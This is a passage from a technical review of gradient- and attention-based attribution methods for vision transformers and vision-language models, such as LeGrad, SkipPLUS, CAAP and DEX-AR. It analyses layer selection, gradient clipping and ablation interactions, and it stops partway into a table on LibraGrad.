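- the layers whose attention weights or token features appear in the derivative
- the layer whose tokens produce the score
- the rule that combines the layer maps, which can be a sum, a matrix product or a set of weights fitted to data

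| Method | Layers differentiated | Tokens behind the score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionCAM | last | last layer | none |
| Grad-CAM on token features | one, picked by testing | last layer | none |
| GAE | all | last layer | matrix product |
| Grad-SAM, AttCAT | all | last layer | sum |
| LeGrad | all | each layer's own | average |

GAE and LeGrad both use every layer but differ in the last two columns, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether the source of the score or the combination rule matters more.

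### Scores from intermediate tokens

LeGrad is the unusual case in the table. For layer $\ell$, Bousselham and colleagues average all the tokens that leave the layer, including the class token, and apply the model's final classifier to the average:

$$\bar z^\ell=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}z_i^\ell,\qquad s^\ell=c^\top\bar z^\ell .$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches and $c$ is the classifier's weight vector for the class. For CLIP, $c$ is the embedding of a text prompt. The method then differentiates $s^\ell$ with respect to the attention weights of layer $\ell$, for every layer.

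Writing out the gradient shows what this choice does. Let $v_j$ be token $j$'s value in head $h$, $W_h$ the linear map that adds the head's output to a token's vector, and $J_i$ the effect of the layer's MLP and residual connection on token $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell h}}=\frac{1}{n+1}\,c^\top J_i\,W_h\,v_j .$$

If we differentiate the final score $S$ instead, the only change to the formula is that $g_i=\partial S/\partial z_i^\ell$ replaces $c/(n+1)$. Here $g_i$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to layer $\ell$'s output for token $i$. Unlike $c$, it includes the effect of every later layer on the score.

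The difference appears even in the last layer. In a class-token model, $g_i$ is zero for every patch in that layer, so the final score has a nonzero gradient only for the class token's row of the attention matrix. LeGrad's score has a gradient for all 197 rows of a ViT-Base, and the class token accounts for only 1/197 of the average, so LeGrad's last-layer score is not the model's logit. This may matter less than it seems, because token $i$ enters the formula only through $J_i$. If the MLP treats all tokens similarly, every row ranks the patches in about the same order.

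In earlier layers, the two choices can rank patches in opposite orders. Suppose token vectors have two entries, and the classifier uses only the first as its "zebra" score. In an early layer, a flank patch has the value $(0,2)$, where the second entry stands for stripes, and a grass patch has the value $(1,0)$. A later layer replaces the first entry with the second. Differentiating LeGrad's score for the early layer gives the flank a gradient of 0 and the grass a gradient of 1. Differentiating the final score gives them 2 and 0, which is correct for this network.

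LeGrad thus assumes that a classifier trained on the last layer's output also works on the tokens of earlier layers. The residual connections make this plausible, because a direction that means "zebra" at the end may already mean something similar a few layers before. The assumption looks weakest in the early layers. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, analysed 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and found that they progress from low-level patterns in early layers to high-level semantics in later ones. If a layer's tokens mostly represent edges and textures, their product with the "zebra" vector has no clear meaning. Bousselham and colleagues don't report how accurately the final classifier recognises images from each layer's averaged tokens, which would test the assumption directly.

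They give two arguments for intermediate scores. A layer's own score, which they call a "proto-decision", isolates the layer's contribution before later layers transform it, and averaging over layers preserves the influence of tokens that matter early and fade later. Both arguments make sense for describing how the model forms its features, but they are less convincing for explaining the prediction, because the later layers are part of the model. If a later layer cancels a token's contribution, a faithful map should leave it out.

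Bousselham and colleagues also compare LeGrad's average over layers to an integral over the model's computation, but the resemblance to Integrated Gradients is superficial. Integrated Gradients is complete because it follows one function along one path. LeGrad differentiates a different score with respect to different weights in each layer, so its results don't have to add up to any particular total.

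The best support for the assumption comes from SigLIP, which uses an attentional pooler instead of a class token. Bousselham and colleagues feed each layer's tokens to the pooler and differentiate with respect to the pooler's attention weights. They don't differentiate any layer's self-attention, so only the tokens change from layer to layer. The pooler was trained only on last-layer tokens, yet LeGrad beat GAE in both the negative test (50.08 against 47.12) and the positive test (18.48 against 22.35, where lower is better). The paper doesn't report a version with only the last layer's tokens, so the early layers may have contributed little.

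On OpenCLIP, an on-off test of intermediate tokens favours using them, but it also varies clipping and needs a closer look of its own.

### How many layers LeGrad needs

Bousselham and colleagues varied how many layers LeGrad averages over on three OpenCLIP models, computing the maps for the true class. In the negative test, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more layers. In segmentation on OpenImagesV7, all three models improved with more layers and then levelled off, with the larger models needing more layers before they did.

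Their explanation is that larger models collect information in the class token over more layers. This fits the maps for the prompt "a photo of a cat", where the signal came almost entirely from the final layers in smaller models but also from lower layers in larger ones.

For ViT-B/16, however, the best number of layers differs between the two tests. Adding layers made its maps match the objects better but made them worse at identifying the patches the model did not need. Choosing the number of layers by segmentation score would therefore make the maps more plausible but somewhat less faithful.

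The levelling off may also come from how LeGrad combines layers. It averages the raw gradients without first putting the layers on a common scale, so a layer with tiny gradients barely changes the map. If the early layers have small gradients, adding them would make little difference whether or not they contain useful information. Each added layer also brings its own score, so the experiment can't separate the value of a layer's attention weights from the value of its tokens.

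### Same architecture, different layers

The most useful layers also depend on how the model was trained. Bousselham and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture (ViT-L/14) and training objective: OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on the Laion400M dataset, and MetaCLIP. For images from PASCAL VOC, they averaged each layer's gradient inside the object's outline, then rescaled the averages so that the strongest layer had the value 1 and the weakest 0.

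The strongest layers were usually near the end of the network. The last layer was strongest in OpenAI's CLIP and the Laion400M model, and the second-to-last was strongest in MetaCLIP. The middle layers of the Laion400M model also contributed more strongly. A layer chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, even one with the same architecture. Bousselham and colleagues cite this as a reason to include many layers instead of picking one.

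Layer sensitivity also depends on the class. For "person", the middle layers were more sensitive than usual across all model sizes and training sets. The researchers suggest that people are so common in the training data that the model recognises them early, but this is a guess because they didn't compare classes by frequency.

The measurement uses only the gradient inside the outline, so a layer with large gradients everywhere looks important even if its gradients don't distinguish the object from the background. Dividing by the gradient outside the outline would separate such layers from those that locate the object.

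### Adding Grad-CAM maps over layers

If LeGrad's lead came mainly from using many layers, Grad-CAM should improve a lot when it uses them too. Bousselham and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16 by averaging Grad-CAM maps over the layers, as LeGrad does with its own maps.

| Method | Segmentation, OpenImagesV7 (high is good) | Negative test (high) | Positive test (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, one layer | 8.72 | 45.26 | 22.86 |
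| Grad-CAM, many layers | 9.51 | 45.31 | 22.54 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 52.27 | 13.97 |

The extra layers hardly helped, partly because the single-layer version already used the layer that had worked best in testing. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the small gain to token features having different ranges of values in different layers, which lets a few layers dominate a sum of features times gradients. They say LeGrad avoids this problem by using gradients alone.

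This explanation is only half convincing. Gradients differ in size between layers too, as their own comparison of the ViT-L/14 models shows. Rescaling each Grad-CAM map before adding it would be an easy test, but they don't report one.

Some evidence suggests that rescaling the layer maps would make the results worse. LayerCAM, a method for convolutional networks, rescales its maps because the early ones tend to be small. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) argue against doing this for vision transformers, because the early maps are noisy and should count less than the late ones. They also mention preliminary measurements that support this. Small values in the early layers may therefore improve the sum.

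### Sums and matrix products

Comparing rollout with raw attention from the last layer is a simple way to see what a matrix product over all layers does, since neither uses gradients. On the OpenCLIP models, Bousselham and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Layers | Negative test, last layer | Negative test, rollout | Positive test, last layer | Positive test, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
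| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 46.97 | 44.36 | 20.23 | 23.03 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 47.14 | 40.46 | 23.49 | 29.46 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 54.42 | 49.37 | 29.25 | 32.91 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 48 | 56.56 | 38.44 | 31.25 | 48.72 |

The last layer alone did better in every comparison, with by far the largest gap on the deepest model. But on a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images, rollout did clearly better, with 53.10 against 45.55 in the negative test and 20.06 against 24.01 in the positive one. Rollout also did better in the deletion test that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran on a ViT, where rollout over 12 layers scored 0.211 and the last layer's attention 0.367 (lower is better). Rollout also beat the last layer on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, although *RISE*, which needs neither attention nor gradients, beat both. Whether a product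 over all layers helps therefore depends on the model, and can differ between two models of the same size.

A product of layer maps can also shrink almost to zero. If every layer passes on a tenth of a token's relevance, 12 layers pass on $10^{-12}$ of it. Mehri and colleagues call this the vanishing attributions problem and found it in ALTI, which combines its layer maps by rollout and sets negative values to zero. On a ViT-Base, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than a random order, but the method was competitive on EVA Large, a bigger vision transformer. GlobEnc, a similar method that doesn't set negative values to zero, failed on EVA Large but not on the ViT-Base. GAE didn't have this problem on any of the models, probably because it adds an identity matrix in each layer, which keeps a direct path open.

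Small differences in the product rule matter too. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, writes GAE's update in a form that adds the identity matrix twice per layer. With $B^\ell$ for layer $\ell$'s attention term, two layers then give

$$(2I+B^2)(2I+B^1)=4I+2B^1+2B^2+B^2B^1 .$$

This version gives the path through both layers half as much weight, relative to the single-layer terms, as GAE's product does. Code that implements it could rank patches differently from the original.

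### Leaving out the first layers

Mehri and colleagues replace the product with a sum, in two versions called PLUS and SkipPLUS. Let $f_\ell$ be the part of the network from layer $\ell$ to the end, $x_\ell$ the tokens that enter it, and $M$ any attribution method. With the layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$,

$$\text{PLUS}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}M(f_\ell)(x_\ell),\qquad \text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{\ell=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1}M(f_\ell)(x_\ell).$$

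With Input×Gradient, PLUS computes a HiResCAM map from the tokens that enter each layer and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS uses only the second half of the layers, which is the last 6 of 12 in a ViT-Base. Unlike LeGrad, SkipPLUS always explains the model's real output. According to Mehri and colleagues, Grad-SAM and AttCAT are special cases of PLUS.

The idea came from DecompX, a method that uses no gradients and tracks each token's share of every vector forward through the network. Its maps were noisy when the tracking began at the first layer and much better when it began later, but the best starting layer was hard to choose. Summing over many starting layers removes the need to choose one. Mehri and colleagues removed layers from the sum one at a time, beginning with the earliest, to see which to drop. The best starting points were the very first layer and the middle one, and starting between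 them, for example at a quarter of the depth, would have been worse than either.

They tested the sums on EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8-by-8-pixel patches, and a ViT-Base trained to find abnormalities in bone X-rays. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images and the X-ray tests 2,000, all with true token masking. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall by a clear margin, though AttCAT was slightly ahead on insertion with EVA Large. Summing also improved ALTI and GlobEnc, whose results rollout had made worse.

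The results don't support dropping the early layers for every method. The final comparison uses the best version of each method, which took only the second half of the layers for Input×Gradient and the plain gradient, but all of them for AttCAT. AttCAT multiplies by attention weights, which may already suppress some of the early noise. Layer settings that did better in the deletion tests tended to do worse in the insertion tests.

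Skipping layers doesn't fix a weak method either. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (2026), Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a variant of Input×Gradient that they credit to the SkipPLUS paper, as a baseline for a method described below. They report the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. On a ViT-L/16, the variant scored −5.54 and ordinary Grad-CAM scored 21.40. Grad-CAM also scored higher on the other three large models. Faridoun Mehri worked on both papers, so a faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. However, the two papers' tests differ, because Izadi and colleagues replace hidden pixels with a constant or a blur instead of removing the tokens.

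### Choosing layers by measured faithfulness

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) picks the starting layer from data instead of using a fixed midpoint, which ignores the differences between models. It multiplies attention weights by their gradients, clips the result, and weights each head by its share of the layer's total absolute gradient. It then adds up the layer maps from a starting layer $m^*$ onwards. To find $m^*$, it tries different starting layers on a validation set and keeps the one with the best insertion or deletion score. This is equivalent to fitting a weight of 0 or 1 for each layer, with all the zeros first.

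They fine-tuned a ViT-Base on five datasets and compared FocusViT with five other methods. Their main measure was faithfulness correlation, which is 1 for a perfect map. As Sula describes it, the tester hides random sets of pixels or patches, adds up the attributions in each set, and correlates these sums with the changes in the model's output.

| Dataset | FocusViT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
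| Flowers | 0.035 | 0.032 (LRP) |
| Dogs | 0.034 | 0.023 (LRP) |
| Indoor scenes | 0.050 | 0.046 (rollout) |
| Caltech-101 | 0.156 | 0.015 (rollout) |
| Pets | 0.064 | 0.024 (rollout) |

FocusViT came first on all five datasets, but only the Caltech-101 result stands out. The correlations are close to zero almost everywhere. On the flowers dataset, FocusViT leads LRP by 0.003, and Ali and colleagues give no error bars.

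It's also impossible to tell how much the choice of layers contributed. Ali and colleagues describe this choice as an improvement on SkipPLUS's midpoint, but they don't compare FocusViT with SkipPLUS or LeGrad, or run it with all the layers included. The head weights or the clipped product could explain FocusViT's lead. Using different measures for selection and evaluation reduces the risk of circularity, but both measures work by hiding parts of the image.

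The sign of the gradient also matters when reimplementing the method. The paper's formula uses the gradient of the loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the right class, so clipping as written would keep the evidence against that class. Other passages refer to the class logits, so the formula probably contains an error.

### A check without gradients

All these experiments compare explanation methods, and a layer can look bad because its gradients are noisy even if its tokens hold useful evidence. Izadi and colleagues avoid gradients by changing the tokens directly. Their method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), works as follows:

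1. Run the model on the image and on a blank white image, and store the token vectors from both runs.
2. For one patch, take its vectors and those of its eight neighbours from the image run, and put them in place of the corresponding vectors in the blank run. Do this in every layer from the first up to a cut-off.
3. Let the model finish the computation, and use the resulting class score as the patch's attribution.
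4. Repeat for every patch.

A patch gets a high attribution if its vectors are enough to make the model see a zebra in an otherwise blank image.

Izadi and colleagues varied the cut-off layer in four large models with 24 layers each. The maps were most faithful at intermediate depths. With an early cut-off, the vectors contained little evidence about the class, and with a late one they contained so much information from the rest of the image that they no longer represented their own patch. Deletion scores depended on the cut-off much more than insertion scores did. Izadi and colleagues chose two thirds of the depth, or layer 16 of 24, for all models. They made this choice using the same 500 images as the main results, but the scores were stable over a wide range of cut-offs, so the choice can't have inflated them much.

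The attention weights may explain why the middle layers work. Through the early layers, patches of an object attended increasingly to other patches of the same object. The gap between this attention and attention to the rest of the image was largest around the middle layers. In later layers, the patches attended increasingly to the background.

Izadi and colleagues showed what the intermediate vectors add by comparing them with pixels. They pasted the same three-by-three block of patches into the blank image before the first layer.

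| Model | Deletion, pixels (low is good) | Deletion, CAAP | Insertion, pixels (high) | Insertion, CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 55.63 | 42.67 | 69.51 | 73.42 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 43.86 | 34.35 | 75.33 | 75.88 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 49.79 | 43.11 | 79.41 | 80.09 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.33 | 31.56 | 64.50 | 64.84 |

CAAP won every comparison, mostly through better deletion scores, but on DeiT3 the advantage was small. (The paper also lists insertion minus deletion, and its values for the pixel version are lower than these columns imply. For CLIP it gives 14.93, but the difference is 31.47. The error makes CAAP's lead look larger than it is.)

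CAAP leaves out the last third of the layers, and SkipPLUS leaves out the first half. These choices need not conflict, because the methods use the layers differently. CAAP tests whether a patch's vectors can carry evidence to the class token, and its replacements in the early layers mainly preserve what the patch contained in the original image. SkipPLUS adds up gradient maps, which are noisiest in the early layers. Both methods use the layers between one half and two thirds of the depth. Grad-CAM worked best on ViT-B/16 at layer 8 of 12, which is also two thirds of the way up. That depth is a sensible place to start testing methods that multiply token features by gradients.

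The case is weaker for gradients of attention weights, which in LeGrad were usually strongest near the end of the network. CAAP replaces whole token vectors, so it doesn't test how the score responds to a single attention weight. Even for token features, the best depth may vary with training. On DINOv2, a model trained without labels, CAAP's highest-rated pixel fell on the object in only 41% of images, compared with 52% for the pixel version. This test measures plausibility, but the result could also mean that DINOv2's token vectors lose information about their own patches before two thirds of the way through the network.

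## What happens when clipping and layer choice are varied together?

LeGrad clips negative gradients and computes a score from every layer's tokens. Removing these choices one at a time shows what each adds to the full method, but not whether one makes the other unnecessary. Clipping might remove noise that averaging over layers would have diluted anyway. Or the extra layers might bring in so many negative gradients that they help much only when those gradients are clipped.

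A two-by-two ablation can tell these cases apart because it tests all four combinations. Write $y_{00}$ for the result with neither choice, $y_{10}$ with clipping only, $y_{01}$ with intermediate tokens only, and $y_{11}$ with both. Clipping then has two measured effects, $y_{10}-y_{00}$ without intermediate tokens and $y_{11}-y_{01}$ with them. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

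$$I=(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})=y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}.$$

If $I$ is zero, the joint gain equals the sum of the separate gains. If $I$ is positive, the joint gain is larger than that sum, which is usually called synergy. If $I$ is negative, the joint gain is smaller than that sum, so the separate gains partly overlap. For tests where a lower result is better, we count a drop as a gain so that the sign of $I$ has the same meaning in every test.

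### LeGrad on two sizes of CLIP

Bousselham and colleagues ran this ablation on two OpenCLIP models, with maps for the true class.

| Clipping | Intermediate tokens | L/14 negative (high is good) | L/14 positive (low) | H/14 negative (high) | H/14 positive (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 47.81 | 20.80 | 57.57 | 21.73 |
| yes | no | 49.32 | 19.95 | 59.55 | 19.50 |
| no | yes | 52.01 | 16.80 | 60.28 | 18.26 |
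| yes | yes | 54.48 | 15.23 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

The gains over the version with neither choice are:

| Gain | L/14 negative | L/14 positive | H/14 negative | H/14 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 1.51 | 0.85 | 1.98 | 2.23 |
| Intermediate tokens only | 4.20 | 4.00 | 2.71 | 3.47 |
| Sum of the two | 5.71 | 4.85 | 4.69 | 5.70 |
| Both together | 6.67 | 5.57 | 4.15 | 3.47 |
| Interaction | +0.96 | +0.72 | −0.54 | −2.23 |

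Intermediate tokens helped more than clipping in every column. Using them increased the benefit of clipping on ViT-L/14 but reduced it on ViT-H/14.

The paper concludes that leaving out either component makes the results worse, which is true in seven of the eight comparisons with the full method. The exception is the positive test on ViT-H/14, where the score using intermediate tokens is 18.26 with or without clipping. The exact tie is a little suspicious, because the same two variants differ by 1.44 points in the negative test, so their maps can't be identical. The paper's main results also give 18.26 for the full method, so if one of the two values is a copying error, it is probably the one without clipping. In that case, the interaction of −2.23 would be wrong too.

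The paper gives no error bars, but we can estimate the sampling error. An accuracy of about 50%, measured on 50,000 images, has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The interaction combines four such results, so its standard error would be about 0.45 points if they were independent. It is probably smaller here, since all four variants explain the same images. The difference between the models is therefore unlikely to be due entirely to which images were sampled. But with only two models, we can't tell whether the interaction's sign depends on model size, training or something else.

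The table also shows that nearly all of LeGrad's lead over GAE on ViT-L/14 depends on intermediate tokens. For the true class, Bousselham and colleagues report that GAE scores 50.37 in the negative test and 20.14 in the positive one. LeGrad scores about the same with clipping alone (49.32 and 19.95), but it scores 52.01 and 16.80 with intermediate tokens alone. On ViT-H/14, where GAE scores 56.56 and about 26, LeGrad does better even without clipping or intermediate tokens, so something else must matter there, such as dropping the attention weights or the matrix product.

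It's less clear what "intermediate tokens" means in this ablation. The table's column is headed "All Layers", and its caption describes the choice as either using intermediate tokens to compute every layer's gradient or using only the last layer's features. The "no" setting could mean either that LeGrad still differentiates with respect to every layer's attention weights but takes the score from the last layer, or that it uses only the last layer's map. In the first case, the gain of 4 to 5 points on ViT-L/14 would be direct evidence for computing scores from intermediate tokens. In the second, the gain could come from using more layers.

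If the second reading is right, the ablation compares only the two extremes, one layer and all of them. An earlier version of the paper recommends the last 40% of the layers (about 10 of the 24 in ViT-L/14) as a good compromise.

### How DEX-AR explains generated text

DEX-AR carries LeGrad's approach over to models that write about images. In a model such as LLaVA, a vision transformer first turns the image into a sequence of image tokens. A language model then reads these together with the user's prompt and writes an answer one token at a time. For each new token, Bousselham and colleagues proceed as follows:

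1. Take the vector at the last position in the sequence, which the model uses to predict the next token, as it leaves layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the model's final output map to this vector and take the logit of the token that the model actually chose. This way of reading intermediate layers is known as the logit lens.
3. Differentiate that logit with respect to layer $\ell$'s attention weights, and keep the gradients for the last position's attention to each image token.
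4. Repeat for every layer, and add up the results with a weight for each head.

Keeping only the last position's attention loses nothing, because each other position's attention weights in layer $\ell$ affect only that position's vector, so their gradients for this logit are exactly zero. LeGrad instead averages over all positions because its score depends on all of them.

The weights favour heads that respond more to the image than to the text. Let $g_j^{\ell h}$ be the gradient for the last position's attention to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Then

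$$w^{\ell h}=\Bigl(\max_{j\in\text{image}}g_j^{\ell h}-\max_{j\in\text{text}}g_j^{\ell h}\Bigr)^+,\qquad a_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h w^{\ell h}\,\bigl(g_j^{\ell h}\bigr)^+ .$$

Suppose a head has gradients of 3, −1 and 0.5 for three image tokens, and its largest gradient for a text token is 1. Its weight is 2, so it adds 6, 0 and 1 to the map. A head whose largest text gradient exceeds its largest image gradient adds nothing.

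Because the weight is itself computed from gradients, doubling all the gradients in a head quadruples its contribution. A layer whose gradients are a tenth the size of another's contributes a hundredth as much, so a map computed from all layers may come mostly from a few. The formula in the paper's main text omits the clipping, which appears only in the appendix.

DEX-AR explains a whole answer by again taking a weighted sum, this time of the maps for the answer's tokens. A token's weight is the largest image gradient in any head or layer minus the largest text gradient, with negative results set to zero. In one description, the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted a pile of suitcases, while "case" got almost no weight because the model could predict it from "suit".

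DEX-AR needs a small change for Florence-2, where an encoder mixes the image and prompt tokens before a separate decoder generates the answer. For this model, DEX-AR differentiates with respect to the decoder's attention to the encoder's output. In all these models, the map shows which image tokens influenced the text, although each token may already contain information from several patches.

The paper also tests the head and token weights together. Bousselham and colleagues generated sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car", so they knew which words named objects and which were filler. They then evaluated LLaVA's maps with several metrics, including a signal-to-noise ratio on a logarithmic scale and the Energy Pointing Game, a percentage score.

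| Weights used | Signal-to-noise ratio (high is good) | Energy Pointing Game (high) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.16 | 44.96 |
| heads | 16.84 | 63.38 |
| tokens | 89.29 | 92.50 |
| both | 96.12 | 95.04 |
| Interaction | −0.85 | −15.88 |

The two gains add up almost exactly on the logarithmic scale. On the percentage scale, they have a large negative interaction, but this was unavoidable because adding the separate gains would have given the version with both a score of 110.92%, above the 100% maximum. An interaction therefore depends on the scale as well as on the methods, and a result close to a limit is weak evidence about whether two choices improve the same thing.

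### The claimed synergy in DEX-AR

For clipping and intermediate features, Bousselham and colleagues report the IoU with object masks from PASCAL VOC. Higher is better.

| Clipping | Intermediate features | LLaVA | BakLLaVA | PaliGemma | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 24.54 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 27.01 |
| yes | no | 33.05 | 32.87 | 22.85 | 26.91 |
| no | yes | 31.56 | 35.09 | 22.90 | 30.44 |
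| yes | yes | 36.34 | 35.85 | 23.55 | 32.48 |
| Interaction | | −3.73 | −4.31 | +0.63 | +2.14 |

Combining clipping with intermediate features gave the best results on all four models, but the gains from the two choices overlapped on LLaVA and BakLLaVA. On LLaVA, clipping alone added 8.51 points and intermediate features alone added 7.02, for a sum of 15.53, while using both added 11.80. The paper uses this result to illustrate a synergistic effect, but synergy would require a combined gain larger than the sum. The overlap was larger on BakLLaVA, where clipping added 5.07 points without intermediate features and only 0.76 with them.

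On PaliGemma and Florence-2, combining clipping with intermediate features improved the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. On PaliGemma, the separate gains were 0.02 and 0.07, and the combined gain was 0.72. On Florence-2, clipping alone lowered the score slightly, from 27.01 to 26.91, but it added 2.04 points when the method also used intermediate features.

The paper's claim that clipping consistently helps obscures this drop, because it cites some gains measured with intermediate features and others measured without them. The gain of 8.51 for LLaVA is without intermediate features, while the gains of 0.65 for PaliGemma and 2 for Florence-2 are with them. Without them, clipping raised PaliGemma's score by only 0.02 and lowered Florence-2's by 0.10. The claim that intermediate features consistently help is better supported, since they raised every model's score with and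 without clipping.

The synergy on PaliGemma is also too small to mean much without error bars. If the IoU had a standard deviation of 20 points across images, the average over 1,000 images would have a standard error of 0.63 points, as large as the interaction. Comparing variants on the same images would reduce the error, but the paper doesn't report enough to say by how much.

The metric makes small differences even harder to interpret. DEX-AR's evaluation keeps the best score from 20 thresholds. The lowest threshold marks nearly the whole image, so even a useless map gets an IoU close to the object's share of the picture. Raw attention scores between 19 and 21 on PASCAL VOC for all four models, which suggests that a useless map may not score far below 20. All four PaliGemma variants score only a few points higher.

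This ablation measures plausibility and LeGrad's measures faithfulness, so the negative interactions on LLaVA and BakLLaVA neither confirm nor contradict the results for ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

The paper reports no removal tests for the four variants, but comparing two of its baselines gives a rough substitute. GAE uses the final logit, while the other baseline multiplies attention by its gradient, computes a separate logit from each layer and adds up the layers. On ImageNet images, with LLaVA, BakLLaVA and PaliGemma, the baseline with separate logits did better in five of six removal tests, though most of the differences were small. In the positive test, where higher perplexity is better, it scored 12.60 against GAE's 11.15 on BakLLaVA, but 1.94 against 2.06 on LLaVA. The two baselines also combine their layers differently, so these results are weak evidence that using intermediate logits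 helps.

DEX-AR's layer setting has the same ambiguity as LeGrad's, and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of it. According to the table's caption, the setting changes the score by determining whether the method uses intermediate features to compute the gradient. According to the appendix's equation, it determines whether the method adds up the maps of all layers or uses only the last layer's map.

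The appendix's equation indicates that the head weights were still applied in the "no clipping" setting. If so, that setting also discards some evidence, because the weights depend on each head's largest gradients and exclude heads that respond more strongly to text. The ablation therefore measures what clipping adds to a method that already filters its gradients in another way.

### Results from other groups

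The four researchers who wrote the DEX-AR paper also worked on LeGrad, so the two ablations are not independent replications. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, studied related choices in attention-based methods. They measured faithfulness by hiding groups of pixels one at a time and checking whether groups with higher attributions had a larger effect on the model's confidence. Using gradients and combining several layers both improved the results markedly. The layer result agrees with LeGrad and DEX-AR, which also benefited from more layers. The gradient result concerns whether to use gradients at all, so it doesn't settle whether clipping helps.

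For models that generate text about images, *GLIMPSE* found that adding layers can also hurt. GAE did much worse with all layers than with only the last 12, which the paper attributes to noise building up from the early layers. GLIMPSE's own method uses every layer but gives them different weights. It scored 1.014 on a measure of agreement with human attention, 71.5% higher than the 12-layer version of GAE, and this lead is far larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.032. Whether early layers help therefore depends on how a method combines them, which neither two-by-two ablation varies.

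## Should the backward pass itself be changed?

All the methods so far use the gradient from ordinary backpropagation, and differ in where they take it and what they do with it. Another option is to change the backward pass itself. The model runs forward as usual, so the prediction stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants or scales some gradients down. There should be a good reason for doing this, because the result is no longer the true gradient of the score and so no longer predicts the effect of a small change.

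### Where gradient times input miscounts

For $f(x)=x\cdot x$ at $x=3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so Input×Gradient attributes 18 to the input. This is twice the output because the product rule counts the output once for each factor. LibraGrad (Mehri et al.) proves that this doubling occurs whenever a network multiplies two quantities whose own attributions add up correctly. Transformers multiply weights by values in attention, and some newer models also use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two branches of the same layer.

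Division has the opposite problem. The numerator contributes $f$, the denominator contributes $-f$, and the total is zero. LayerNorm divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Input×Gradient, summed over the vector's entries, measures how the score responds to exactly that kind of rescaling. For LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift, the sum for output entry $i$ is

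$$\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)_i}{\partial x_j}=(x_i-\mu)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the sum.

Suppose a token has the vector (3, 3, 1, 1), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the first entry after normalisation, which is 1.

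| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Input × ordinary gradient | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with the denominator held constant | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | |
| Input × that gradient | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

LayerNorm works on each token separately, and a token's attribution is the sum over its entries, so the cancellation happens token by token. In a class-token ViT, the patch vectors entering the last layer affect the class token only through that layer's LayerNorm. Input×Gradient therefore gives each of these patches an attribution of almost exactly zero, whatever the image contains. Grad-CAM avoids the exact cancellation because it averages the gradients over tokens before multiplying.

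Smooth activation functions add a milder error. GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate that depends on the same input. At $x=1$, SiLU outputs 0.731, but input times gradient is 0.928.

### Completeness with the biases included

To say exactly what is wrong here, we need a form of completeness that doesn't depend on a baseline. FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, extends Input×Gradient to the bias terms, the learned constants that layers add to their results. Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if, at every input,

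$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ at $x=3$, the input contributes $3\times2=6$ and the bias contributes $-1$, which gives the output of 5.

Convolutional networks with ReLU activations have this property. Near almost any input, each ReLU either passes its signal unchanged or blocks it, so the whole network acts as a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Residual connections preserve the property because they only add. BatchNorm, the usual normalisation in these networks, also preserves it, because after training it divides by a stored number rather than one computed from the current input. Mehri and colleagues attribute the historical success of gradients on convolutional networks to this property.

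That explanation overstates the value of FullGrad completeness. The earlier saturated function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has an output of 1 and a gradient of zero at $x=2$. It is built from a ReLU and biases, so FullGrad is complete for it, but FullGrad assigns the whole output to a bias and nothing to the input. The attributions sum to the output, but they are useless as an explanation.

FullGrad+ sums Input×Gradient over the tokens that enter each layer, as PLUS does, and then adds the bias terms. It therefore counts the score roughly once per layer, so it isn't complete even when FullGrad is.

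### What LibraGrad changes

LibraGrad replaces the derivatives of four operations and leaves their outputs alone:

| Operation | Output, unchanged | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
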